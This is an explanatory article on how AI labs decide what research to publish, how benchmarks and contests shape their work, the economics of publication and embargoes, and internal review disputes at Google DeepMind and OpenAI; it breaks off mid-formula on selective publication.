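# How AI labs decide what to publish, and how public benchmarks shape what they research

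## What AI labs publish and what a benchmark is

An AI lab is an organisation that builds artificial intelligence systems and does research on them. The largest labs are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, while universities and non-profit institutes run smaller ones. Labs publish some of their results and withhold others. A publication is any public account of a result, such as a conference paper, a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review), a technical report, a blog post or a system card. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests, issued with the model. A lab withholds a result when it keeps the result secret or announces it without the details that others would need to check or repeat it.

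Many published results take the form of a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores let people compare systems they cannot inspect, and labs earn much of their recognition from them. The heads of technology companies now tell shareholders how their models scored on MMLU, a test of about 14,000 college-level multiple-choice questions, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. It is therefore hard to study what a lab discloses separately from which benchmarks it aims at.

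### What a lab can disclose about one result

Suppose a lab has trained a model to translate English into German. The claim is that this model translates better than earlier ones, usually with a score attached. The method is the model's design and training procedure. The code is the software that carries out the method, and it matters separately because written descriptions leave gaps. The statistician David Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, recalls that researchers who tried to reproduce computational work from papers kept running into undocumented steps and human decisions. The data are the examples used to train and test the model. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. The failures are experiments that came to nothing, tests on which the model does badly, and flaws that the lab knows about.

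A lab can disclose any of these without the others. Newcomers are most likely to be confused about weights, since people often call a model with public weights "open". *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure indicators: 34 on what went into the model (data, computing power, cost), 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use after release. Among companies whose main model has public weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 out of 100, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. Someone who downloads a model from the second group can run and modify it but may still know little about how the company made it.

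### From the Transformer paper to the GPT-4 report

Eight researchers working at Google described the Transformer, a new design for language-processing models, in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). The paper reported the best scores to date on two standard tests of machine translation. It also gave nearly everything a reader would need to reproduce the work: the architecture, the public training data, the optimiser settings, the hardware and a link to the code. A reader with one machine of the kind they used could have retrained the larger model in three and a half days. The paper also reported that a second way of representing each word's position in a sentence made no difference.

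Six years later OpenAI announced GPT-4, which it described as a Transformer-style model, based on the design Google had published. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains many more scores than the 2017 paper but far less about how the system achieved them. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as its reasons for leaving out the model's size, hardware, training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), dataset construction and training method. It did not say which reason applied to which detail, so readers cannot tell how much it withheld to protect the public and how much to protect the company.

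| | Vaswani and colleagues, 2017 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A headline score | 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, English to German | 86.4% on MMLU |
| Architecture | Full description, with layers and dimensions | "Transformer-style"; size withheld |
| Training data | Public sets of about 4.5 million and 36 million sentence pairs | Public and licensed data, not itemised |
| Hardware and time | One machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, 3.5 days | Withheld |
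| Training settings | Optimiser, learning-rate formula, regularisation | One technique named: learning from human feedback |
| Code | Link to training and evaluation code | Software for running tests; no training code |

A lab can report a score and leave out what others need to repeat it, as OpenAI did with its MMLU figure. OpenAI stated that the model saw five worked examples before each question, and that the figure belongs to the base model, the version before the final round of training on human feedback. An outsider with access only to the finished product could not rerun the test on the same model. Building an equivalent model would take the architecture, the data and the training method, all of which OpenAI withheld. If the model had seen the test questions during training, some of the 86.4% would reflect memory. OpenAI checked for this, though nobody without the training data can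 repeat the check. It disclosed that parts of one benchmark, BIG-bench, had accidentally entered the training data, and it dropped that benchmark from its results.

One chart in the same report is an example of selective disclosure. To show that it had predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, OpenAI plotted prediction error against training compute, but expressed compute as a fraction of GPT-4's total. Readers can see the shape of the curve but not how much computing power GPT-4 took. The report is still more than an advertisement. OpenAI attached a long system card, published weak results alongside strong ones (such as a rating in the bottom 5% on the programming-contest site Codeforces), and said it planned to give further technical details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh secrecy against scientific value.

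Other leading labs have moved in the same direction. In 2025 Google DeepMind, the successor to part of the group behind the Transformer, introduced stricter review rules for its own papers. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford HAI at Stanford University, covers 95 notable models from 2025. Of these, 80 came out without their training code and 4 with open-source code, whereas in 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. The sample is a hand-picked list of prominent models, so these numbers don't describe the whole field. Stanford HAI also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts (the number of weights), dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models.

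The transparency index also suggests that AI companies are disclosing less. Wan and colleagues report that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because they rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added companies that they had not scored before. But part of it reflects a real drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Not every company is secretive, though. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

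### Benchmarks, contests and open problems

The word "benchmark" came into computing from purchasing. In the 1960s and 1970s, buyers ran the same standard programs on several vendors' machines to decide which to buy. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces this history and gives the definition that later writers build on. It defines a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric, which together represent some task or ability and which a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. The task is the particular problem as the dataset represents it. The metric summarizes performance as a single number, and a system with the best number is "state of the art" on that benchmark. For MMLU, the dataset is the list of questions, the metric is the percentage of right answers, and the ability is something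 like academic knowledge. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) widens the definition to include tests in which people interact with the system.

A test is a benchmark only if a community uses it, which is the easiest part of the definition to overlook. If nobody else uses a test, a lab has no other results to compare its own with.

A score also depends on more than the system and the questions. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) puts this in a formula, written for image processing but just as apt for language models:

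S(F; B, Π, T, C)

Here S is the score of a method F. B is the benchmark, including the choice of examples and metric; Π is the protocol for running the test; T is the procedure the developers used to select and tune their system; and C is the resources they allowed it. If a lab leaves out Π, T or C, two scores that look comparable may not be. For example, the GPT-4 report lists scores on GSM-8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, of 92.0% for GPT-4 and 58.8% for Minerva, an earlier Google model. GPT-4 was given five worked examples before each problem and had been trained on part of the benchmark's training set, while Minerva was given eight examples. OpenAI disclosed these differences in its table, but a reader who saw only the two percentages would attribute the whole gap to a difference in ability. For today's systems, the protocol includes the harness, the software around a model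 during a test that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their benchmark scores. It can stay open for years and accept new entries at any time. A contest has a deadline. Its organizers pose a problem, fix the scoring rule, and rank the entrants or award a prize when time is up. Some contests use a blind test, in which the entrants and, ideally, everyone else don't know the answers at the time of submission. CASP, a long-running contest in predicting protein shapes, is the best-known example. A test whose answers nobody knows yet is better protected than one with a secret answer key, because the key can leak.

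An open problem is an unsolved question that someone publishes for anyone to work on, without ranking those who try. Unproved conjectures in mathematics are a familiar example. An open problem has no deadline and may have no metric, since a half-finished proof does not score 50%.

### The common task framework

Most machine-learning benchmarks descend from an arrangement that researchers in speech recognition and translation worked out in the 1980s. *50 Years of Data Science* (Donoho, 2017) uses the linguist Mark Liberman's name for it, the common task framework, and lists its three ingredients. The first is a public training dataset of correctly labeled examples. The second is a group of enrolled competitors, who each use those examples to work out a rule that predicts the labels of new ones. The third is a scoring referee, which runs each submitted rule on test data that the competitors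 have never seen and automatically reports its accuracy.

Everyone trains on the same data, so a higher score points to a better method rather than better data. Memorising the training examples doesn't raise the score, because the test data stay hidden. Automatic scoring takes little effort and ignores reputation, so even an unknown team can prove a 1% improvement.

This last feature responded to an embarrassing episode in machine translation research. According to Donoho, who follows Liberman's account, the Bell Labs engineer J. R. Pierce reviewed American work in the field in the 1960s and judged it prone to "glamor and deceit". He thought researchers admired impressive theories of language and paid too little attention to whether the translations were any good. His review nearly ended the work in the United States for decades. Research revived when a group at IBM obtained Canadian parliamentary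 records in matching English and French versions and began to measure progress against them. By the late 1980s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had adopted the framework for its translation programme, and the standards agency NIST held the hidden test data and acted as referee. Work also became faster. Raji and colleagues note that researchers who had once updated their results twice a year could now evaluate an experiment every hour.

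Donoho passes on some general lessons that Liberman drew from the experience. Error rates fall by a roughly constant percentage each year until they level off at a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. Most progress comes from many small improvements. Shared datasets also turn out to have uses that nobody planned for. Donoho goes further and says that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the framework systematically. He is an advocate of the framework, and the causation could partly run the other way, since a task with a clear right answer is easier both to score and to learn.

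By 2023 Donoho had come to think that a contest and shared data were not enough without shared code. His example is the Netflix Challenge, which offered $1 million for better predictions of viewers' film choices. Netflix supplied the data and the ranking, but the teams did not generally share their code, so other researchers could not easily build on the leaders' work. Donoho credits the recent speed of AI research to fields where data, code and challenges were all freely available. The strongest form of that claim is hard to reconcile with Stanford HAI's finding that the most capable models of 2025 are the least transparent. But closed labs still draw on work that others published openly, especially the Transformer.

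GPT-4's MMLU score has few of the ingredients on Donoho's list. The test questions and scoring rule were shared, but the training data were private, and OpenAI was both competitor and referee. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, losing common training data fundamentally changes what a benchmark can show, because a weaker model may score higher just by being better prepared for the test. The institute suggests, as one remedy, giving every model the same task-specific training before testing it. Outsiders can't know how much a model was prepared for a test unless its developer discloses it, and Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately reports how far its training data overlap with its test data.

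### The decisions a lab faces

A lab that has a result, or a problem that it would like solved, faces a series of choices.

1. Does publishing bring the lab more than it costs, when competitors will read the same paper?
2. Who has to approve the publication, inside the lab and outside it?
3. Could the result help someone to do serious harm, and should the lab then keep it back?
4. How much should the lab release, to whom, and when?
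5. If it has a problem to pose, should it set up a contest or publish an open problem?
6. Should it enter a contest such as CASP, where other people choose the questions and do the scoring?
7. Which benchmarks should its researchers work towards, and how should it report the scores?
8. What should it do when outsiders test its claims and disagree?

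## What a lab gains and loses by publishing

Publishing can bring a lab recruits, credit for being first, free checking by outsiders, influence over the methods other people use, and trust. It also helps competitors, exposes weaknesses and takes up staff time. Most of these gains and losses have no market price. Economists have estimated the value of two of the gains, the freedom to publish and the credit for being first, but they studied biologists rather than AI researchers.

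### Hiring

Researchers build their reputations on work that people outside their company can read. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), calls this skill-signalling and thinks the most talented young researchers gain the most from it. A company that wants to hire them therefore has a selfish reason to let them publish. For about a decade, technology companies acted on this by drawing academics out of universities with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. After ChatGPT appeared, the top AI companies began asking staff to keep their achievements secret.

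If researchers value publication, they should accept lower pay to keep it. This is hard to see in ordinary salary data because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing several job offers to the same person. He surveyed 107 biologists seeking permanent research jobs, most of them at the end of postdoctoral posts, and concentrated on the 66 who had at least two research offers. Jobs that allowed publication paid about 25% less than other offers to the same person, although permission to publish made almost no difference to pay when he compared offers across different people. The average offer was a little over $60,000, so the freedom to publish cost a typical biologist something like $15,000 a year.

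Stern considered two ways that publishing could affect pay. Scientists may accept lower salaries because they like taking part in public science. Companies may also profit when their scientists publish, because those scientists hear about other people's discoveries sooner, and may share that profit through higher salaries. The lower pay suggests that the first effect is larger, but the evidence is thin. The salary analysis used 123 job offers, and more than nine in ten allowed publication, so the estimate depends on perhaps a dozen that didn't. When Stern left out academic jobs, which makes the comparison closer to an AI company's position, the pay gap shrank and was only marginally significant.

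Google DeepMind may show whether AI researchers feel the same way, since it made publishing harder and its staff have been leaving at a higher rate. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. Its share of such hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% three years later. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules.

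That coincidence doesn't show that the rules caused the departures. Both comparisons start well before April 2025, when the Financial Times first reported the rules, and each gives only a starting and a final figure, so we can't tell whether the fall began before or after the change. The departures also had other possible causes. Current and former employees told Nolan about cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, falling morale, and the appeal of owning shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. DeepMind also reorganised itself around Gemini, Google's commercial model, which disappointed people who had joined to do open-ended science. The publication rules may be another result of that shift towards commercial work.

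Of those who left DeepMind in the past 12 months, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI withhold basic facts about their leading models, so they are odd choices for someone whose main complaint is secrecy, although they may give researchers more freedom on other subjects. Specialists in language models and related systems made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners. This is consistent with the new rules driving people out, since the rules concern generative AI, but rivals probably want these specialists most anyway. A better test would compare departures from teams whose papers fell under the rules with departures from other teams, before and after the change.

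### Credit for being first

Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first, and they call a team that was beaten to publication "scooped". Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much a scooped team loses in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals in the field require authors to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, before publication. The archive usually keeps the entry hidden for two to six months, until about the time the paper appears.

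Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams had uploaded the same structure before any of them could see a competitor's entry. All the teams had finished the work, so the second to publish would have been first if the winner had not existed. The winner might still have been the better team, but Hill and Stein found the outcomes hard to predict from the teams' records, and they adjusted for the differences they could observe.

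Hill and Stein found that scooped papers received 21% fewer citations than the papers that beat them to publication, or 44% of the pair's total. Most of the gap came from journal editors' decisions, which left the second paper in a less prestigious journal. Among papers in the same journal, the difference was only 4%. Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who expected scooped papers to fare much worse than they did.

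| | Scientists' estimate | Found in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost, relative to the winner | 59% | 21% |

A lab's fame also affects how citations are split. A well-known team that published before an obscure one received 65% of the pair's citations, while an obscure team that published before a well-known one received only 46%. If credit in AI works the same way, a famous lab can delay a paper and lose less than its researchers fear. Being scooped may hurt the researchers more than the lab, since scooped scientists received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and scooped newcomers 34% fewer. A junior researcher and her employer can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to delay a paper.

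The penalty for publishing second could be higher or lower for AI methods than for protein structures. A protein structure has one right answer, so a second paper mostly confirms the first. Two AI labs rarely produce exactly the same thing, and the second may get a better score. AI labs can also publish on their own websites, where no journal editor can penalize them for coming second.

Competition for credit also affects how carefully people work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein modelled a scientist deciding how long to spend on a project. More time improves the work but raises the risk that someone else publishes first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush these projects and do them worst. The protein data fit this prediction. Kellogg Insight (2025), a business-school magazine, reports that scientists in the most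 competitive races uploaded their structures two months faster than those working on lower-priority proteins, and that their work was significantly worse. The pattern could have another cause, such as the most interesting proteins being harder to solve. But Stein (2021), in her doctoral thesis, reports that the pattern is weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first, as one would expect if competition causes it.

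### Checking, trust and standards

Outsiders who have a lab's method and code can try it on new data, find mistakes and suggest improvements without the lab paying them. Their checks also give customers and regulators a reason to believe the lab's claims. The usual example of a company that lacked such checks is Theranos, which reached a valuation of $9 billion by claiming it could diagnose hundreds of diseases from a drop of blood. It had no peer-reviewed paper to support its technology and proved to be a fraud. A company can instead show its data privately to investors or regulators, but researchers who studied health start-ups argued that this "cannot replace more open scrutiny by the scientific community", Healthcare Dive reported.

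Publishing can also make a lab's way of working the standard one. Bostrom notes that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had all released free software for building machine-learning systems. If other researchers adopt a company's software, their improvements work with the company's own systems, and new recruits already know how to use it. A software company can also give a program away and then sell support for it. Google's Transformer became a far more widely used standard, though Google's competitors have benefited from it too.

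Investors do not seem to reward publishing directly. In July 2026 Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted a preprint, *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, about 317 private AI companies valued at more than $1 billion. They counted the papers each company had led, rather than just contributed to. Herald Business reports that 166 of the companies, or 52.4%, had led none. The 16 most productive accounted for 59.9% of the papers and 92% of the citations. The correlation between valuation and number of papers was 0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero. Before Theranos collapsed, Ioannidis had criticised it for its lack of published research.

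The main limit of the preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, is that it did not count blog posts and technical reports. Loisel and his colleagues searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints, and found 2,077 that qualified. The omission matters a great deal in AI, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the preprint. The report quotes Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, who explains that peer review can take months or years and that many start-ups announce their work in posts and reports instead, sometimes with code or data. A company could release a well-documented model this way and still be one of the 166. Ghosh thinks the place of publication matters less than whether outsiders get enough code, data or weights to check the claims.

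The near-zero correlation is based only on companies that had already reached $1 billion, so it doesn't show whether papers help a young company get that far. Many of the 317 may also do little research that anyone would want to read. The list excludes Google and Meta because it covers only private companies. Country also seems to matter, since Grasso (2026) notes in *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche* that the Chinese companies published more consistently than the American ones.

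### What publishing costs, and why patents help so little

The biggest disadvantage of publishing is that competitors can use the paper. They save the time and money they would have spent finding the method, including on approaches that failed, and can put both into improving it. In some industries patents solve this problem, because a company can disclose how its invention works and still stop others from selling it. 许 quotes Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, who says that drug companies can patent the discoveries they publish, but AI companies often gain little by disclosing a technical advance.

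Patents protect AI methods less well than drugs, largely because of what each kind of patent covers. A drug patent can cover a particular molecule. Anyone can buy a pill and analyse it, so copying is easy to prove, and a competitor who alters the molecule generally has to run new clinical trials. With an AI method, a competitor can change a few steps and get much the same result, and it uses the method inside its own data centres, where the patent holder can't look. Patent offices also resist claims to pure mathematics, which is what many AI methods come down to. To get a patent, the lab normally has to describe the method in public, so it gives up secrecy for weak protection.

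Google patented some aspects of the Transformer. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, told 许 that nobody has paid Google for it, and that the 2017 paper has become a classic cautionary tale. His account is fair on licence fees, but it leaves out whatever Google gained from recruits, reputation and other people's improvements to its design.

Publication can also expose a product's weaknesses. A paper on how often a model gives wrong answers helps the people who rely on the model, but competitors can also use it in their sales pitches. Nolan, citing the Financial Times, writes that DeepMind's stricter rules made it harder to publish this kind of work as well as commercially valuable techniques. A lab that withholds such a paper loses outside help with the fault, and it looks worse if someone else finds the fault first.

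Publishing also takes time that researchers could spend on the next model. They have to write the paper, tidy the code so that others can run it, and do extra experiments for reviewers. The researchers who criticised health start-ups accepted this point and did not want small companies to divert excessive resources to peer-reviewed papers.

### A worked example of an embargo

An embargo, a fixed delay between finishing a paper and publishing it, can reduce what a lab loses when rivals copy its work. In an invented example, a lab finds a cheaper way to train models, and each month that it alone has the method is worth $10 million. Rivals would need 8 months to discover the method themselves, but only 2 to copy it from a paper.

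If the lab publishes at once, its lead lasts 2 months instead of 8, a loss of $60 million. If it waits 6 months before publishing, rivals finish copying the method in month 8, when they would have discovered it anyway, so publishing does not shorten its lead.

For any set of numbers the loss is:

loss = V × max(0, R − E − C)

V is the value of a month's lead, R is the time rivals need to rediscover the method, C is the time they need to copy it from a paper, and E is the length of the embargo. The "max" means that the loss can't fall below zero. In the next table, V stays at $10 million and C at 2 months, while R varies.

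| Rivals would rediscover the method in | Loss if published at once | Loss after a six-month embargo | Shortest embargo with no loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $0 | $0 | None needed |
| 5 months | $30m | $0 | 3 months |
| 8 months | $60m | $0 | 6 months |
| 12 months | $100m | $40m | 10 months |
| 24 months | $220m | $160m | 22 months |

A single embargo for all papers suits only some of them. Six months protects nothing if rivals would find the method in two months, and is far too short if they would take two years. The lab can also lose credit by waiting. In the five-month case, rivals have the method a month before the embargo ends and may publish it first. To keep both its lead and its credit, the lab has to publish after month R − C and before month R. That window is only as long as the copying time, which is two months in this example.

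In practice nobody knows R. Suppose the lab thinks rivals are equally likely to need 4 months or 12. The average is still 8, but the six-month embargo now costs an average of $20 million, because it costs nothing in the first case and $40 million in the second. There is also an even chance that rivals will have the method before the paper appears. The lab can also shorten R by accident. If it announces a result without the method, rivals learn that the method exists and is worth looking for. Staff who leave take knowledge with them, and three competitors hired 60% of the people in Zeki's count of recent DeepMind leavers. If tight publishing rules do drive researchers away, a lab that adopts them to protect its lead could shorten it.

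The lab still has to weigh the $60 million against the gains. The comparison is hard because each paper has its own cost, while the hiring benefit comes from a general reputation for letting people publish, which no single paper changes much. A manager who judges papers one at a time will see a large loss and a tiny gain every time, and could refuse them all without ever deciding the lab should be secretive.

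### Effects beyond the lab

Bostrom looked beyond the lab's own gains and losses and asked whether openness is good for everyone. Openness here mainly means releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. He thought it was good in the short run, because any number of people can use an idea at once, so a published method spreads faster and benefits more people. He expected the effect of extra openness to be small, because so much AI research was already public.

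Bostrom was less sure about the medium run. If a law or a strong social norm forced every company to be open, companies might spend less on research because they could no longer profit from keeping it to themselves. They would still have some reasons to do research. A company needs skilled researchers of its own to understand other people's discoveries, and it has a head start while others copy its work. It may also own something that its discovery makes more valuable, as a mining company does when it finds a way to reach its own buried ore. Bostrom could not say which effect would be larger. He was more optimistic about a single lab choosing to be somewhat more open about its basic research, which he thought would probably speed up progress and do some net good.

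The Transformer supports his view that published ideas spread and that people use them. His account of hiring has held up less well. When he wrote, most leading developers were highly open, and he said one reason was that talented researchers wanted openness. OpenAI and Anthropic now disclose much less, yet Zeki estimates that their research and engineering staffs have grown by about 97% and 152% a year since 2022, though from small bases. High pay and valuable shares seem able to make up for a good deal of secrecy. This fits Stern's finding that biologists treated publication as one benefit among several and gave it up for higher pay.

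In the long run, Bostrom worries about the period just before someone builds an AI system far more capable than people. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them will be close to the front. He imagines a leader whose system works but needs another six months of safety work. If its lead is small, it can't pause that long without letting a less careful competitor overtake it. A safety measure that makes the system run much more slowly carries the same risk. Having more developers near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. In the invented example, the lab could have fitted six months of safety work into its eight-month lead, but immediate publication would have cut that lead to two months.

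He also saw an advantage in a close race, because one small group would find it harder to keep the benefits of advanced AI to itself. Readers will weigh the two differently depending on whether they fear an accident or a monopoly more. Both are separate from the danger that someone will deliberately use a published result to do harm.

Nobody can yet test the long-run argument directly, but some indirect evidence supports parts of it. Hill and Stein's work on proteins supports the claim that close competition makes people less careful, although those scientists were racing for credit rather than for control of a technology. The Transformer supports the claim that openness makes competition closer, since Google's paper gave OpenAI the design on which it built a rival product. But the race has continued even though the leading labs have published less since 2023, and Nolan still describes Google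 as pushing to close the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic. More publishing might have made the race even closer, or staff who change employers may carry enough knowledge between labs to keep it close anyway. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised a different doubt, telling 许 that AI research may hasten the arrival of models that cause serious social and safety problems whether labs publish it or keep it secret.

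Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals was probably good for people alive today and for future generations. He had more doubts about openness in source code, general science and possibly capabilities. A lab could follow this advice by publishing a way to detect dangerous behaviour in a model while withholding a cheaper way to train one. The advice is harder to apply when the same technique improves both safety and capabilities, as when a better way of making models follow instructions also makes them more useful to customers.

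## Who approves a publication, inside the lab and outside it

A researcher and their manager rarely decide alone whether to publish a paper. At most AI companies, staff need permission before they show unpublished work to outsiders, and several departments may have to agree. Outside evaluators are independent organisations that test a lab's models or examine its practices. They must accept the lab's terms before it shows them confidential material, and those terms usually cover what they may publish.

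### A paper's route through internal review

Companies organise internal review differently, but an invented paper can illustrate the usual steps. A team has found a way to run a chatbot on half the computing power, and has also found that the faster version makes more mistakes on medical questions.

The team's manager checks that the experiments are sound and that the paper credits earlier work. A lawyer looks for personal data and licensed material, and asks whether the company wants a patent, since in Europe publishing before filing normally rules one out. Someone from the product side asks how much the paper would help a rival. Communications and policy staff ask how a journalist or a regulator would read the sentence about medical mistakes. If the method could help someone do serious harm, the company may also review the paper for potential misuse.

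The reviewers can clear the paper, ask for edits, delay it or refuse it. Edits can improve a paper by correcting a mistake. They can also remove the medical finding and keep the faster chatbot, so that every sentence left is true but the paper could still mislead a hospital. A delay protects the company's lead but can hold up publication for longer than the stated period, because each of the main AI conferences takes submissions only once a year. The reviewers may never state a refusal, and the authors instead wait for one more approval until the result is out of date.

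Each extra reviewer whose approval is required lowers the chance of publication. If four people must all agree, and each independently approves 90% of papers, about 66% get through (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The figure would be closer to 90% if the four tended to object to the same papers. Reviewers also have a reason to be cautious, because they will be criticized if they let a trade secret out, but nobody outside the company can complain about a useful paper they never knew existed.

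### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported on Google DeepMind's stricter rules for publishing research, which seven current and former research scientists had described to the newspaper. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reprints part of the story, the company introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit and results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than others. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now.

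Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports the former researchers' claim that DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The Financial Times' source for one such case said the company feared that the paper would look like retaliation. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel, but a wish to make Gemini look good can't explain that decision. Withholding research on the faults of Gemini and OpenAI's models left the public less informed about two widely used products.

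Google DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that the changes helped researchers, who had been frustrated at spending time on papers that had no chance of approval. The person said DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year and did not block papers about security flaws, but released those papers after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws.

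Both accounts could be true, because a company can publish hundreds of papers and still refuse to publish most of those on its main product. The seven scientists were anonymous and DeepMind has not published its rules, so outsiders cannot tell what counts as strategic or how many papers it has refused.

Some critics probably expected too much harm from the rules. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian start-up that builds AI tools for science, doubted that DeepMind would now release a project as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, as readily as before. But the embargo reportedly covers generative AI papers of strategic value, and a six-month wait would have delayed biologists' access to AlphaFold only briefly. The refusals matter more than the embargo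 because a refused paper has no release date.

### Earlier disputes at Google, and a later one at OpenAI

Google and its researchers had quarrelled over review well before 2025. In December 2020 Reuters reported that the company had added a check for "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or the sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation. In one case a senior manager told researchers to strike a positive tone in a paper on recommendation systems, but also wrote that they should not hide from the real challenges. The researchers removed references to Google's products. Google justified the check internally by saying that apparently harmless projects increasingly raised ethical, legal or reputational problems. Several of its researchers thought the company was starting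 to interfere with studies of technology's potential harms.

The best-known dispute began a few weeks before that report. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender of the University of Washington and others. They warned about the energy that large language models use, the prejudices the models absorb from web text, and the ease with which people mistake fluent output for understanding. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She set conditions, including an explanation of who had reviewed the paper and how, and said she would arrange to leave if Google didn't meet them. Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says the company fired her.

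Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the team had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues answered that Google had not usually enforced the two-week requirement, and that internal reviewers normally looked for confidential material, not for gaps in the discussion of related research. Missing citations are a fair criticism, but authors can usually add them. It matters more whether Google held this paper to a standard that it did not apply to flattering ones, which only its review records could show.

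The paper came out in March 2021, about three months after Gebru left Google. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives only her side, and wrongly says that Google fired her for refusing to retract published work. Google could not stop the paper because some of its authors worked elsewhere. A lab has much less power over a paper with outside co-authors than over one written entirely by its own staff.

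The third Google case concerned a rebuttal of a paper the company had already published. In 2021 its researchers reported in *Nature* that a machine-learning system could arrange the components of a computer chip in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. Satrajit Chatterjee, another Google researcher, led a team that tested the claim and wrote a paper disputing that the system beat existing methods. Google declined to publish it and dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022. He sued, alleging that the company had punished him for objecting. Google said that it had dismissed him for cause, that it had investigated the rebuttal and found it below its standards, and that it stood by the peer-reviewed results. It also says it has used the system's layouts in its own chips.

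Google cited quality when it objected to Gebru's paper and to Chatterjee's, and it may have been right about either. But a company has a conflict of interest when it judges the quality of criticism of its own work, and Google could have let journal or conference reviewers decide.

In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish economic research on the harm AI might do, such as job losses. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left the company, had told colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in an internal message that a company that releases AI should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects. OpenAI told WIRED that it had widened its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, and that the work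 covered disruption as well as benefits. It is harder to prove or disprove that a team has gradually changed what it studies than that a particular paper was refused.

### How true papers can give a false picture

A company can mislead the public without publishing anything untrue. Suppose its researchers complete 100 studies of its products, 60 with favourable results and 40 with unfavourable ones. Reviewers approve 90% of the favourable studies and 30% of the unfavourable ones. The public then sees 54 favourable papers and 12 unfavourable ones, so 82% of the published papers are favourable, compared with 60% of all the studies completed.

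The general rule is:

published odds = true odds × (a / b)

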